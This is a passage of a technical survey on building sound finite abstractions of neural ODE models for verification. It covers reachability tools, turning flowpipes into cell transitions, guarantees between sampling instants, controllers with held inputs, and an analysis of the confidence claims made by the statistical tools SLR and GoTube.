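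Sayed and colleagues also tested image classifiers that contain a linear neural ODE, with 676 or 1,690 state variables. For pixel changes of up to 0.5/255, NNV 2.0 verified 49 and 50 of 50 images on the two networks, while TNODEV verified 29 and 30. TNODEV's faster mode took 0.83 seconds per image on the larger network, compared with 166 seconds for NNV 2.0. For changes of up to 1/255, TNODEV verified only one of 50 images on each network, while NNV 2.0 still verified nearly all of them. The linear flow turns a box into a tilted polytope, which NNV 2.0 can represent exactly with a star set. TNODEV encloses the polytope in a new box, whose total width was seven to eight times that of the input box.

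### Matching the tool to the model

For a nonlinear tanh model with a few state variables, CORA or an interval Taylor solver is a sensible place to start. DiffReach becomes more attractive as the dimension or the number of cells grows, and it also suits ReLU models. Mixed monotonicity is worth trying when rotation is weak and the builder can add one of the repairs above. The dimensions in the table are the largest in the tests described here, not hard limits. Being able to enclose one set in 72 dimensions doesn't make a grid of cells in 72 dimensions feasible.

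| Method | Largest dimension tested | Activation inside f | Suitable cells | Guarantee for the exact flow, apart from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star sets (NNV 2.0) | 1,690 | None (linear model) | Any size | Exact end set |
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 12 | Smooth | Small, with short steps | Encloses end set and tube |
| Mixed monotonicity (TIRA, TNODEV) | 12 | Any with a bounded derivative, if a tube is available | Small, with little rotation | Encloses end set only if the builder adds the solver's error |
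| Boundary propagation | 12 | Depends on the underlying tool | Large, in few dimensions | Same as the underlying tool, once the interior is filled |
| Taylor models with CROWN (DiffReach) | 72, with known equations | Smooth or ReLU | Small, or larger with splitting | Encloses end set and tube |
| Simpler network plus disturbance | 3 | Any for which a verifier can prove the error bound | Larger than the widening that ε causes | Encloses end set and tube if the tool for the linear pieces does |

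## Turning a flowpipe into cell transitions

Once a reachability tool has enclosed the trajectories from each cell, the builder must turn those enclosures into a list of cell pairs. This is mostly simple geometry, but a carelessly written program can miss transitions at the edges of cells, at the border of the region or when the tool fails. The list also covers only the sampling instants unless the builder takes extra steps to cover the times between them.

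### The algorithm for sampled time

Start with closed cells, meaning boxes that include their own faces, which together cover the region of interest X. Add one extra state, OUT, that stands for everything outside X. Then, for each cell A:

1. Run the reachability tool from the whole of A for time τ. Call its enclosure of the end set W.
2. If the run failed, add transitions from A to every cell and to OUT, and move on to the next cell.
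3. Otherwise, add A → B for every cell B that has at least one point in common with W.
4. If any part of W lies outside X, also add A → OUT.

OUT needs outgoing transitions. If leaving X counts as a failure under the claim, a self-loop is enough, because the first visit to OUT already refutes the claim. If trajectories may leave X and come back, OUT also needs a transition to every cell.

Reissig and colleagues give their overflow cells no transitions. This suits their purpose of designing controllers, because no input is allowed in a cell without transitions, so the controller must avoid it. In verification, the same choice would remove every trajectory that leaves X and returns.

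### Why the result is sound

Take any state x in a cell A, and let y = φ_τ(x).

1. The point y belongs to the end set of A, so if the run succeeded, y is in W.
2. If y is in a cell B, then W and B have y in common, and step 3 of the algorithm added A → B.
3. If y is outside X, then W is partly outside X, and step 4 added A → OUT.
4. If the run failed, step 2 added both transitions.

Every move of the model therefore has a matching transition, which is the soundness condition. The earlier safety argument then applies, with OUT as one more cell.

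The only fact about the tool that the proof uses is that W contains the end set. The abstraction is therefore sound for the exact flow, the solver or the physical system, depending on which one's end set W contains.

The proof also justifies two ways of removing extra transitions. If two tools each produce a sound list of successors for A, every real successor is on both, so the builder can keep only the cells they share. The builder can also split A into smaller boxes, enclose the end set of each, and give A all the successors of its pieces. Reissig and colleagues suggest the second method because it tightens the transitions without adding cells to the abstraction.

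### The cell [0.4, 0.5]

For this cell of the running example, with τ = 0.5, the second-order Taylor step gave W = [0.486, 0.604]. Number the cells from 0, so that cell i is the interval from −2 + 0.1i to −1.9 + 0.1i. An interval [lo, hi] inside the region meets the cells from

⌈(lo + 2)/0.1⌉ − 1 to ⌊(hi + 2)/0.1⌋,

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up to a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. (If lo is exactly −2, the first number is −1 and the program raises it to 0.) For W, the two numbers are 24 and 26. The algorithm therefore adds transitions from [0.4, 0.5] to itself, to [0.5, 0.6] and to [0.6, 0.7]. W lies inside [−2, 2], so there is no transition to OUT. The exact end set touches the same three cells, so none of these transitions is superfluous.

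Rounding up and subtracting 1 differs from rounding down only when lo falls exactly on an edge, in which case it also includes the cell below that edge. In n dimensions, the program computes one such range for each coordinate, and the successors are all combinations of indices from these ranges.

### Shared edges

Closed cells overlap at their edges, which can create paths in the abstraction that no trajectory follows. In the running example, the equilibrium at 0 belongs to both [−0.1, 0] and [0, 0.1]. The end set of [0, 0.1] is about [0, 0.128], which touches [−0.1, 0] only at 0. The abstraction therefore has a transition from the positive side to the negative side, and further transitions lead down towards −1.29, even though no trajectory crosses 0.

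Half-open cells such as [0, 0.1) would avoid this in exact arithmetic, but a validated solver rounds the lower end of W outwards to slightly below 0, so the transition reappears. Shifting the grid by half a cell puts the equilibrium in the middle of a cell, so only one cell, instead of two, has paths to both sides.

### Enclosures that are not boxes

CORA returns zonotopes, NNV 2.0 can return star sets, and the LRT tools return ellipsoids. The simplest way to handle any of these sets is to replace W in the algorithm with the smallest axis-aligned box around it. The proof still holds because the box contains W. For a zonotope with generators g₁, …, g_m, the half-width of the box in coordinate i is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' i-th entries.

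The box can add many transitions if W is long, thin and tilted. A thin set that runs diagonally across a block of 10 × 10 cells touches fewer than 30 of them, but its box touches all 100.

A second pass can remove most of the surplus transitions. Along any direction d, a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_m extends from d·c − s to d·c + s, where s = |d·g₁| + … + |d·g_m|. If a cell's extent along d does not overlap this interval, the two sets are disjoint and the program can drop the transition. One such direction is enough to prove this, however the program finds it. If the program finds none, it keeps the transition.

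### Failed runs

A program can easily treat a failed run as successful. A solver that stops before time τ may still return the last set it computed, so the program has to check that the final time is τ. If an overflow has turned the bounds into NaN ("not a number"), every comparison with them is false, so a simple intersection test finds no successors.

Reissig and colleagues point out that an enclosure computed with interval arithmetic will also be unbounded if some trajectory of the model actually diverges before time τ. The rule for failed runs covers this case too, because a diverging trajectory has left X, so the cell has a transition to OUT.

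The rule is sound, but if one failed cell is reachable in the abstraction, then every cell is, and any safety proof that depends on avoiding some of them fails. A bound on the speed often gives a much shorter list of successor cells. Suppose the velocity is a linear output layer applied to tanh neurons, with weights w_ij and biases b_i. Each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so the i-th velocity component never exceeds |b_i| + |w_i1| + |w_i2| + … in magnitude. In time τ, no trajectory can move further than τ times this bound in coordinate i, so the failed cell needs transitions only to cells within that distance in every coordinate.

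In the running example, the rough enclosure [0.12, 0.78] used earlier for the Euler error bound serves the same purpose. If the run for the cell [0.4, 0.5] failed with τ = 0.5, that cell would need transitions only to the seven cells that intersect the enclosure.

### Crossing a forbidden band between samples

Suppose now the states strictly between 0.6 and 0.7 are forbidden and the builder has chosen τ = 2. The end set of [0.4, 0.5] is about [0.795, 0.897], so the abstraction has transitions from this cell to [0.7, 0.8] and [0.8, 0.9]. All later transitions lead to higher cells. No reachable cell overlaps the forbidden band, so the model checker finds no violation.

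Yet every trajectory from this cell crosses the band and spends about half a time unit inside it. The abstraction is sound for the states at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, but its result does not apply to the times in between.

*Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (Das, Sawarkar and Jagtap, 2025) lists as one of the three main weaknesses of abstraction-based control that most methods give guarantees only at the sampling instants. There are two common remedies.

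The builder labels each transition with every cell that the flowpipe meets along the way. Without control inputs, all transitions from a cell can share one label, since they come from the same flowpipe. For τ = 2, the flowpipe from [0.4, 0.5] runs from 0.4 to about 0.897, so the label includes the cell [0.6, 0.7], which the flowpipe crosses.

For a safety claim, it is simpler and more precise to compare the flowpipe directly with the forbidden set and mark A as unsafe if they intersect. If a trajectory is in the forbidden set at some time between the k-th and (k+1)-th samples, the flowpipe of A_k contains that state, so A_k is marked. If a check finds no marked cell, the system is therefore safe at all times. The same approach detects trajectories that leave X and return within one sampling period.

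Labels need more care when they are used to show that trajectories reach a goal. Every trajectory from the cell visits the goal if one of the flowpipe's sets lies entirely inside it. If the flowpipe only overlaps the goal, there may be no trajectory that enters it.

*Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (Li, Liu and Ozay, 2015) handles both kinds of claim with one rule. A cell gets a label such as "safe" or "in the goal" only if the label holds throughout a box of radius δ around the cell's reference point, and the cell's reachable tube must stay inside that box. The paper proves that results then carry over to continuous time for every formula of linear temporal logic without the "next" operator, which has no meaning for a continuous trajectory. For the cell [0.4, 0.5] with τ = 2 and reference point 0.45, δ must be at least 0.447.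 This box contains the forbidden band, so the cell loses its "safe" label.

The builder can **enlarge the forbidden set** by vτ/2 and check only the sampled states, where v is a bound on the speed and τ is the time between samples. This works because any state between two samples is within τ/2 of one of them in time, and therefore within vτ/2 in distance. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) explicitly assumes such a bound over all states, inputs and disturbances.

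This remedy needs no flowpipe, but it ignores the direction of motion. In the running example, the speed between 0 and 1.29 is at most 0.208, so for τ = 2 the forbidden band widens to [0.392, 0.908]. This correctly rules out [0.4, 0.5], but it also rules out [0.8, 0.9], even though every trajectory there is moving away from the band and the cell's flowpipe never comes near it.

### Why a list of sets is not a tube

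Some tools return a set for each of many closely spaced times. That list is not necessarily a tube, because it can miss states that trajectories visit between those times. In the running example, the sets for the trajectories from [0.4, 0.5] are about [0.590, 0.704] at time 1 and [0.795, 0.897] at time 2. If the states between 0.72 and 0.78 were forbidden, neither set would touch them, although every trajectory passes through them between times 1 and 2.

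Joining neighbouring sets with their convex hull closes this gap in one dimension, but not in general. In the pendulum, a state at distance 1 from the centre moves along an arc. Over a time of 0.5, the arc bulges about 0.031 beyond the straight line between its ends, so the hull of two small sets would miss part of the motion. If M bounds the acceleration and the sets are a time h apart, widening the hull by h²M/8 is enough, because no trajectory gets further than that from the straight line between its ends. For the pendulum, this gives 0.03125.

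The first version of LRT has this gap in its main output. Cyranka and colleagues compute tight balls at equally spaced times and cover the times in between with the much coarser boxes that CAPD produces along the way. Those boxes form a tube, but using them loses most of the method's precision.

Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability*, state plainly that LRT is not sound in continuous time. Their successor, CLRT, enlarges each ball until it covers the whole interval up to the next time point:

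1. It chooses the longest time step over which the flow deforms the set almost linearly.
2. It estimates the radius needed to cover the step by solving an optimization problem, under the simplifying assumption that f is convex there.
3. It passes the enlarged ball to a solver for logical formulas, which either proves that no trajectory leaves the ball during the step or reports a possible escape. After such a report, CLRT increases the radius and tries again.

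The assumption in step 2 is usually false for a nonlinear system, but it affects only the first guess. The tube is sound because of the solver's proof in step 3.

The running example also shows that a shorter time step gives a tighter enclosure. To cover the trajectories from [0.4, 0.5] for half a time unit, a ball centred at 0.45 needs a radius of about 0.150, so it extends from 0.300 to 0.600, although no trajectory goes below 0.4. With a step of 0.05, a radius of 0.060 is enough. On their benchmarks, Cyranka and colleagues found that CLRT's tubes compared favourably in volume with those of CAPD.

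Many other tools already return a tube. The boxes that pass the Picard test cover whole steps, so a chain of them is a valid flowpipe. The builder only has to make the program read those boxes and not the tighter sets at the ends of the steps.

### Transitions without a clock

The builder can also do without τ and record a transition A → B whenever some trajectory can cross from A into a neighbouring cell B through their shared face. Let n be the vector perpendicular to the face, pointing from A into B. If n·f(x) is negative everywhere on the face, the flow there runs from B to A, so no trajectory crosses from A into B. The program therefore bounds n·f over the face with interval arithmetic or a network verifier, and leaves out A → B only if the upper bound is negative.

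This check requires no integration, so it has no truncation error or wrapping effect. The face has one dimension fewer than the cell, which makes the network easier to bound. For a small ReLU network the check can be exact, because linear programming finds the maximum of n·f over each piece of the face where the network is linear.

On a regular grid of closed cells, the rule also covers trajectories that pass through a corner, where several cells meet. Let R be the union of all cells that the abstraction can reach from the initial cells, and suppose a trajectory leaves R.

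1. Let x be the trajectory's last state before it leaves. Since there are only finitely many cells, some cell D outside R contains states of the trajectory arbitrarily soon afterwards. D is closed, so it contains x as well.
2. Let A be a reachable cell that contains x. In each coordinate where A and D lie on opposite sides of x, the velocity at x is either zero or points towards D.
3. Change these coordinates one at a time. This leads from A to D through cells that all contain x, and each change crosses a face on which n·f(x) is at least zero. The rule keeps all these transitions, so D is reachable, which contradicts the choice of D.

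The trajectory therefore stays in R at all times, including between samples. In the running example, the velocity is positive at 0.5 and at 0.6, so the abstraction contains the path [0.4, 0.5] → [0.5, 0.6] → [0.6, 0.7]. This path immediately shows the crossing of the forbidden band.

However, the rule discards the relative speeds in different directions. For the pendulum, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, trajectories can leave every cell where x is positive and y is negative through the left face and the bottom face. The abstraction therefore contains a path straight down to the border of the region, whereas the real trajectories move in circles.

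The abstraction also has no information about time. A transition A → B means that a trajectory in A may cross into B, but it may also stay in A forever, as it does at an equilibrium. Proving that trajectories eventually reach a goal therefore requires a separate argument that they leave each cell on the way. It is enough to find a direction in which the velocity is at least some c > 0 throughout the cell. If the cell has width w in that direction, every trajectory leaves within time w/c. On [0.4, 0.5], the velocity is at least 0.169, so every trajectory leaves within 0.6 time units. On [0, 0.1], no such c exists because 0 is an equilibrium.

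Abate and colleagues define a transition between two regions of their hybrid automata wherever the dynamics pass through a shared face. In practice, they add a transition between any two regions that share at least a corner, which is faster to check and still sound. Each region keeps its linear differential equation, so the result is not a finite abstraction. Their experiments needed 6 to 32 regions, far fewer than a grid would. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds a simpler version with a constant velocity in each region.

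### When a controller holds an input

Many neural ODEs have the form dx/dt = f(x, u), where a digital controller sets the input u at each sampling instant and holds it constant for time τ. The builder chooses a finite set of inputs, runs the algorithm once for every pair of a cell and an input, and labels each transition with its input.

Reissig and colleagues define the required link between system and abstraction, which they call a feedback refinement relation. For cells, it has two conditions:

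- Every input that the abstraction allows in a cell is possible at every state in that cell.
- For each such input, every cell that contains a possible next state is a successor in the abstraction.

The older alternating simulation relation requires only that at least one cell containing the next state is a successor. It also lets the real controller use a different input from the abstract one. As a result, the real controller may need the exact state. With a feedback refinement relation, the controller needs only the current cell, so it can be a lookup table if the abstract strategy has no memory. Reissig and colleagues prove that their relation is necessary and sufficient for this kind of controller.

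The word "every" in the second condition matters when a state lies on an edge shared by two cells. A sensor may report either cell, so the controller must have a valid input for both. Peper and colleagues use a weaker rule that requires only one of the two cells as a successor, which is enough for verification but not for control.

If measurements can be wrong by up to ε, the builder encloses the trajectories from the cell widened by ε and adds a transition to every cell within ε of their end set. Widening only the end set is not enough, as Reissig and colleagues show with a four-state example in which a controller designed that way may never reach its target. Li and colleagues also allow for delayed measurements by widening the starting set to cover the motion during the longest possible delay.

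Failed runs are easier to handle in control. The builder can leave the successor list empty, provided that the design algorithm treats an empty list as forbidding that input in that cell. This gives the controller fewer options but doesn't make the result unsound.

With many inputs, the enclosures have to be cheap. Reissig and colleagues follow only the trajectory from the cell's centre and bound how far the others can stray from it. If r is the vector of the cell's half-widths and w bounds the disturbance in each velocity component, the half-widths after time τ are at most

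e^(Lτ)·r + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls)·w ds.

Here L is a matrix whose diagonal entries are upper bounds on ∂f_i/∂x_i and whose off-diagonal entries are upper bounds on |∂f_i/∂x_j|, over a convex region that contains the trajectories. As with the Lagrangian methods, the program must also enclose the end point of the central trajectory.

On a three-dimensional vehicle model with about 91,000 cells and 49 inputs, the method computed all 37 million transitions in 2.25 seconds. Using a single L for all inputs raised the number of transitions by 16%, and the abstraction no longer contained any controller that could do the task.

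Storing so many transitions can take too much memory. Majumdar and colleagues train a neural network to reproduce the successor lists of a finished abstraction, measure the network's largest error over all cell-input pairs, and widen the network's output by that amount. The measured error is a true bound because there are finitely many pairs and the program checks them all. On their benchmarks, this reduced the memory needed to design a controller by a factor of about 130,000 on average.

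### What has been tried on neural ODEs

Published examples of the full sampled-time construction mostly use known differential equations or networks that run in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues applied it to discrete-step models of human handwriting, and *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024) also abstracts discrete-step networks. For neural ODEs, researchers have computed end sets and tubes from individual starting sets, but nobody seems to have published a complete grid of transitions built from them.

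| Construction | Where researchers have carried it out | What a neural ODE still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cell transitions at sampling instants | Known equations; discrete-step networks | One enclosure per cell, including integration error |
| Margins for the time between samples | Known equations | A proved bound on the network's speed, or a tube for each cell |
| Continuous-time tubes | Known equations; neural ODEs from single starting sets | Repetition over all cells |
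| Face crossings | ReLU neural ODEs, with a linear equation kept in each region | Bounds on the network over each face of a grid |
| Feedback refinement relations | Known models of a vehicle and a landing aircraft | One enclosure for each pair of a cell and an input |

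## Using statistical tubes and stating what they guarantee

The tools described so far bound the worst case at every step, and these bounds can grow very large over many steps. Statistical methods instead follow randomly chosen trajectories and compute a set that should contain all the others with a stated probability. Two such methods exist for neural ODEs. Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) is a theoretical algorithm that Gruenbacher and colleagues published in 2020. GoTube is the working tool that followed it, and Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues describe its theory and tests in *GoTube* (2022).

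An abstraction built from these methods is at best sound with some probability, which can be much lower than the confidence level the user asks for.

### How the methods compute a ball

Both methods start from a ball of radius δ around a state x₀ and return a ball that should contain all the end states at a chosen time t. They aim to bound the largest value of d(x), the distance between φ_t(x) and φ_t(x₀), over the starting ball.

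1. **Sample the surface.** The flow map sends boundaries to boundaries, as noted earlier, so the end state farthest from φ_t(x₀) comes from a starting state on the surface. The program draws random starting states there.
2. **Integrate.** A numerical solver follows the centre and the samples to time t. Let m be the largest distance d(x) among the samples.
3. **Propose a radius.** The proposed radius is μm, where μ is a tightness factor above 1. With μ = 1.1, the ball reaches 10% farther than the most distant sample.
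4. **Draw caps.** Around each sample x, the program finds a cap, which is the part of the surface within some distance r of x. It chooses r so that d stays at or below μm throughout the cap.
5. **Stop or continue.** From the sizes of the caps, the program computes a probability that one of them contains the farthest point. If this is at least 1 − γ, it returns the ball. Otherwise it draws more samples.

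Sampling is useful only in two or more dimensions, since two trajectories already settle the one-dimensional running example.

### The radius of a cap

The radius of a cap depends on the stretching factor, the norm of the flow map's gradient, which the Lagrangian tools also use. If it is at most λ around x, moving a distance r from x raises d by at most λr, so SLR uses

r = (μm − d(x))/λ.

SLR gets λ from interval arithmetic over a region that contains the cap. A smaller region gives a smaller λ and hence a larger cap, so the algorithm adjusts the region and the radius until they fit together. It also runs a gradient search from each sample that lies outside the existing caps, to find a point with a larger distance. (SLR's pseudocode returns m as the radius and omits μ. The text has the correct radius, μm.)

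The SLR paper reports no experiments. When the GoTube team implemented its algorithm, it took too long even on the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle. They blamed the interval arithmetic, the gradient searches and the computation needed to follow many samples.

GoTube drops the gradient searches and replaces the interval bound with an estimate. It computes the stretching factor λ_x at each sample and assumes that the factor grows by at most Δλ per unit of distance. Within the cap it is then at most λ_x + Δλ·r, so r has to satisfy λ_x·r + Δλ·r² = μm − d(x). The positive solution is

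r = (−λ_x + √(λ_x² + 4Δλ(μm − d(x)))) / (2Δλ).

For example, suppose λ_x = 1 and μm − d(x) = 0.1. The radius is 0.1 if the stretching factor is constant and about 0.092 if Δλ = 1.

To estimate Δλ, GoTube draws pairs of starting states and divides the difference between their stretching factors by the distance between the states. It takes the largest of m′ such quotients, repeats this n times, and fits a generalized extreme value distribution, a family used to model the largest value in a large sample, to the n maxima. It then lowers the fitted curve to allow for sampling error and any misfit, and takes a high quantile of the lowered curve as Δλ.

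### How many samples it takes

Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that the number of samples SLR needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ, but exponentially with the dimension.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. The flow of the pendulum from earlier sections is a rotation (λ = 1), so every sample has d(x) = δ and every cap has radius (μ − 1)δ. With μ = 1.1, each cap covers about 3.2% of the circle, and 143 samples give 99% confidence. In an eight-dimensional system that also only rotates, the same μ would require about 320 million samples. Raising μ to 1.5 reduces this to about 4,600.

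Gruenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a large μ and lowering it only if the resulting ball touches an unsafe region. Someone building an abstraction could likewise compute every cell with a large μ first, then use a smaller μ to recompute only the cells whose extra transitions prevent the proof.

### Why the computed confidence can be too high

Both papers treat a cap's share of the surface area as the probability that the cap contains the farthest point, x*. If sample x has a cap with share p_x, the probability that every cap misses x* is then the product of 1 − p_x over all samples. The confidence is 1 minus this product.

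This would be correct if the radius of each cap were fixed before the sample was drawn, but the radius depends on d(x), so samples with short distances get large caps and samples near x* get small ones. If μm is smaller than the true maximum, no valid cap can contain x*, because every point in a valid cap has a distance of at most μm. Further samples elsewhere still raise the computed confidence.

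A linear flow in 12 dimensions can preserve the first coordinate and shrink the other eleven almost to zero. If the initial set is a ball of radius 1, the distance d(x) is then the absolute value of x's first coordinate, so the true maximum is 1. For a random point on the surface, this absolute value averages about 0.24. Most samples therefore have large caps, but none of those caps reaches x*.

With μ = 1.1, the formula reaches 99% after about 1,300 samples. By then, the largest sampled distance is typically about 0.82, which gives a ball of radius 0.9 when the correct radius is 1. The ball is large enough only if some sample has a first coordinate of at least 0.91, which has a probability of about 2%. Raising that probability to 99% would take about 276,000 samples. A hundred simulated trajectories plotted with the ball would almost certainly all lie inside it.

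SLR has the same formula, but here its gradient search would reach x* from almost any sample. GoTube has no such search.

The GoTube paper proves only that some number of samples is enough. The proof replaces every cap with one whose radius is a lower bound on all their radii, which removes the dependence on d(x). A program could use the same idea as a stopping rule by drawing a first batch of samples, fixing the radius at (μ − 1)m/λ, where m is the largest distance in that batch, and then counting only new samples. This gives a valid confidence, but it would take about 35 trillion samples in the 12-dimensional example. The rigorous version is therefore practical only in a few dimensions or with a large μ.

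### Random pairs and the farthest point

SLR's λ is a proved bound, whereas GoTube's Δλ is computed from random pairs. The underlying lemma shows that a new maximum over m′ random pairs is unlikely to exceed Δλ. The proof then applies Δλ to the pair formed by a sample and x*. That pair isn't random, because x* is the state that the flow carries farthest away.

Random pairs also give a poor estimate of how fast the stretching factor changes locally. In 12 dimensions, two random points on a sphere are usually about 1.4 radii apart, and only about one pair in 22,000 is closer than half a radius. If the stretching factor rises steeply in a small part of the surface, most of the quotients will average that rise over a longer distance and underestimate its steepness.

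The lemma also needs a lot of data. It lowers the fitted curve by at least √(ln(1/g)/(2n)), where g = 1 − √(1 − γ) is roughly γ/2. The lowered curve must still reach 1 − g, so this correction can't exceed g. For γ = 0.01, n must be at least about 105,000, even if the distribution fits perfectly.

The GoTube paper reports a 99% tube for the Dubins car from 20,000 samples. These form at most 10,000 separate pairs, which is too few for the lemma. Using each sample in many pairs would give more quotients, but the lemma requires independent quotients, and these would not be independent. Unless the program drew extra samples, the lemma doesn't support the stated 99%.

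A builder can avoid the estimate by proving a bound on how fast the stretching factor varies. Interval arithmetic can provide this bound for a smooth network and a short sampling time, but it has the drawback that GoTube was designed to avoid.

### Two versions of the theorem

The GoTube preprint defines the quantity to be bounded as the maximum of d over the whole starting ball. The conference version, by Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, defines it as the maximum over a set of m′ points in the ball and changes the theorem about caps in the same way.

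The conference statement is closer to what the lemma can support, which also concerns m′ random draws. But it is too weak for an abstraction, because soundness must cover every state in the cell. In the 12-dimensional example, a ball of radius 0.9 would very probably contain the end states of 1,000 new random starting states but still miss part of the end set. The preprint's statement would be strong enough, but its proof applies the random-pair bound to x*.

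So neither version proves that a ball returned by GoTube contains the whole end set with probability 1 − γ.

### Solver error and the number of time points

The confidence level covers only the random choice of samples. GoTube computes the trajectories in *stochastic_reachtube.py* with an ordinary adaptive solver from the JAX library. Its default tolerances of 10⁻¹⁰ make a large numerical error unlikely but, as with any adaptive solver, they don't guarantee a bound on the error.

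If each sample's computed end point is provably within e of the exact one, adding e to the ball's radius covers the error in the distances. A validated solver started from each sample can provide this bound. The centre's error needs no extra margin, since the ball can be centred on any known point. The stretching factors need a separate error allowance.

It also matters whether the confidence applies to one time or to all of them. Gruenbacher and colleagues write that SLR's confidence holds for the whole tube, but the algorithm checks each time point separately. The defaults in GoTube's code, a time span of 10 and a step of 0.1, give 100 balls. By the union bound, the probability that at least one ball fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. With γ = 0.01 for each ball, that sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing about the tube as a whole. With this bound, a joint confidence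 of 99% requires γ = 0.0001 for each ball.

GoTube reuses its samples from one time to the next, so failures at neighbouring times probably tend to occur together. The true joint confidence may therefore be higher than the union bound gives, but nobody has proved by how much.

An abstraction for the sampling instants needs only one ball per cell, at time τ. If the guarantee must also hold between those instants, the abstraction needs more balls per cell and one of the previous section's methods for filling the gaps between the balls.

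### From a ball to cell transitions

The cells are boxes, so the builder has to start from a ball that contains the whole cell. In two dimensions, the smallest such ball has 1.57 times the area of a square cell. In eight dimensions it has about 65 times the cell's volume, and in 12 dimensions about 970 times. If the cell is longer in some directions than in others, the builder should first rescale the coordinates to make the cell a cube.

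The end set grows accordingly. If an eight-dimensional flow leaves every state where it is and μ = 1.1, the computed ball is about 3.1 cell widths across. Its bounding box therefore covers at least four cells along each axis, or 65,536 cells, though the ball itself touches fewer. To test a cell, the program moves each coordinate of the ball's centre to the nearest value inside the cell, which gives the cell's closest point to the centre. The ball touches the cell exactly when that point lies within the ball's radius of the centre.

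Another option, which the published algorithms don't use, is to sample the faces of the box directly. The argument about boundaries works for a box as well as for a ball. So does the rule with a fixed cap radius, as long as the program uses the smallest share of the box's surface that a cap of that radius can cover.

Once the program has a ball for each cell, it can apply the algorithm from the previous section unchanged, including the rule for failed runs.

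### Combining the confidence of many cells

From here on, we assume the builder has repaired the method so that each ball fails with probability at most γ. The abstraction is sound if every ball contains its end set. The running example has 40 cells, so with γ = 0.01 the union bound gives a joint confidence of only 60%. If the program draws fresh samples for each cell, the runs are independent and the joint confidence rises to 67%. For a joint confidence of 99%, each cell needs γ = 0.00025.

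This increases the number of samples only moderately when that number depends on ln(1/γ), as it does in SLR. Reducing γ from 0.01 to 0.00025 multiplies the number of samples by 1.8. Even for the vehicle model with 91,000 cells mentioned earlier, the factor is only 3.5 for a single input.

Under GoTube's lemma, the required number of maxima per cell grows roughly with 1/γ². For γ = 0.00025 it is about 290 million, which is prohibitive.

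A builder who needs only the cells reachable from the initial ones can compute them during the search and give the i-th cell a failure probability of γ/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most γ, however many cells the search visits. The program must draw new samples for each cell because earlier results determine which cells the search visits.

### What such an abstraction may claim

With those repairs, a builder could write, "If the stated bounds on solver error and on the stretching factor hold, this abstraction contains every transition of the exact flow with probability at least 99%."

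The probability refers to the random samples drawn during construction, so it doesn't mean that 1% of trajectories may escape. If the resulting abstraction is sound, a safety proof based on it covers every permitted starting state for all time. Otherwise, the abstraction is missing at least one transition, and checking it again won't reveal this. The confidence doesn't fall as the system runs longer, because the model checker uses the same transitions at every step.

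Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees are weaker. They allow a small fraction of starting states to have no matching transition, and they hold with high probability over the samples. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) constructed abstractions with PAC guarantees in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*. Their method doesn't need the system's equations, only the ability to find the successors of chosen states.

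A simple version shows the difference. For one cell, draw N random starting states, simulate each for a time τ, and record the cells they reach. Suppose we know that the successors are among K candidate cells. For any particular set of candidates that together receive more than a fraction ε of the starting states, the probability that all N simulations miss it is at most (1 − ε)^N. There are 2^K such sets, so

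N ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/β))/ε

samples are enough. With probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the starting states then lead to an unrecorded cell.

The cell [0.4, 0.5] of the running example has seven candidate successors, the cells that meet its rough enclosure [0.12, 0.78]. With ε = β = 0.01, the formula gives 946 samples. Only about 1/850 of the cell leads to [0.6, 0.7], so 946 random simulations miss that transition about a third of the time. When they do, the abstraction is unsound because it lacks a real transition, but the PAC guarantee still holds because 1/850 is less than ε.

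The error can also accumulate. The bound of ε applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, for example uniformly across the cell. After one sampling period, the flow may have concentrated the states in the part of a cell whose transition is missing. A claim about k sampling periods therefore needs a further argument about how the states are distributed at each step.

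| How the builder finds the transitions | What is random | What the result allows |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic enclosures | Nothing | A proof for every starting state |
| SLR with a fixed cap radius and a bound on solver error | The samples | The same proof, with a stated probability that it is valid |
| GoTube as published | The samples | Strong evidence at best, with no proved confidence for the whole cell |
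| PAC sampling | The samples and the starting state | A bound on the fraction of starting states whose next move is missing |

GoTube's balls can still help in building a sound abstraction. They give a quick, rough estimate of the end sets' size before any cells are chosen, and they can be used to check how much of a deterministic enclosure is slack. If a sampled end point lies outside a supposedly sound enclosure by more than the solver's error, there is a bug.

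### Two evaluations that disagree

The GoTube team compared their tool with LRT-NG, LRT, CAPD and Flow* on the two cart-pole models with neural controllers described earlier. With μ = 1.1 and a confidence level of 95%, the average volumes of the tubes were:

| Controller and time span | LRT-NG | GoTube |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Neural ODE, 10 s | Blew up | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
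| Liquid time-constant network, 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Liquid time-constant network, 10 s | Blew up | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |

The tubes from the other three tools blew up in all four cases. The differences in volume look enormous partly because they compound over 12 dimensions. In the first row, GoTube's tube is only about 3.6 times narrower in each dimension.

A test with larger starting sets, on a model of a robot arm, is more relevant to abstraction. With a starting radius of 0.05, the average volume of GoTube's tube over 2.5 seconds was about 230 times smaller than that of LRT-NG's. With a radius of 0.5, the average over 0.1 seconds was five times smaller. LRT-NG's tube was tighter on the original robot-arm benchmark, which has a starting radius of 0.005, and on the heart-cell model.

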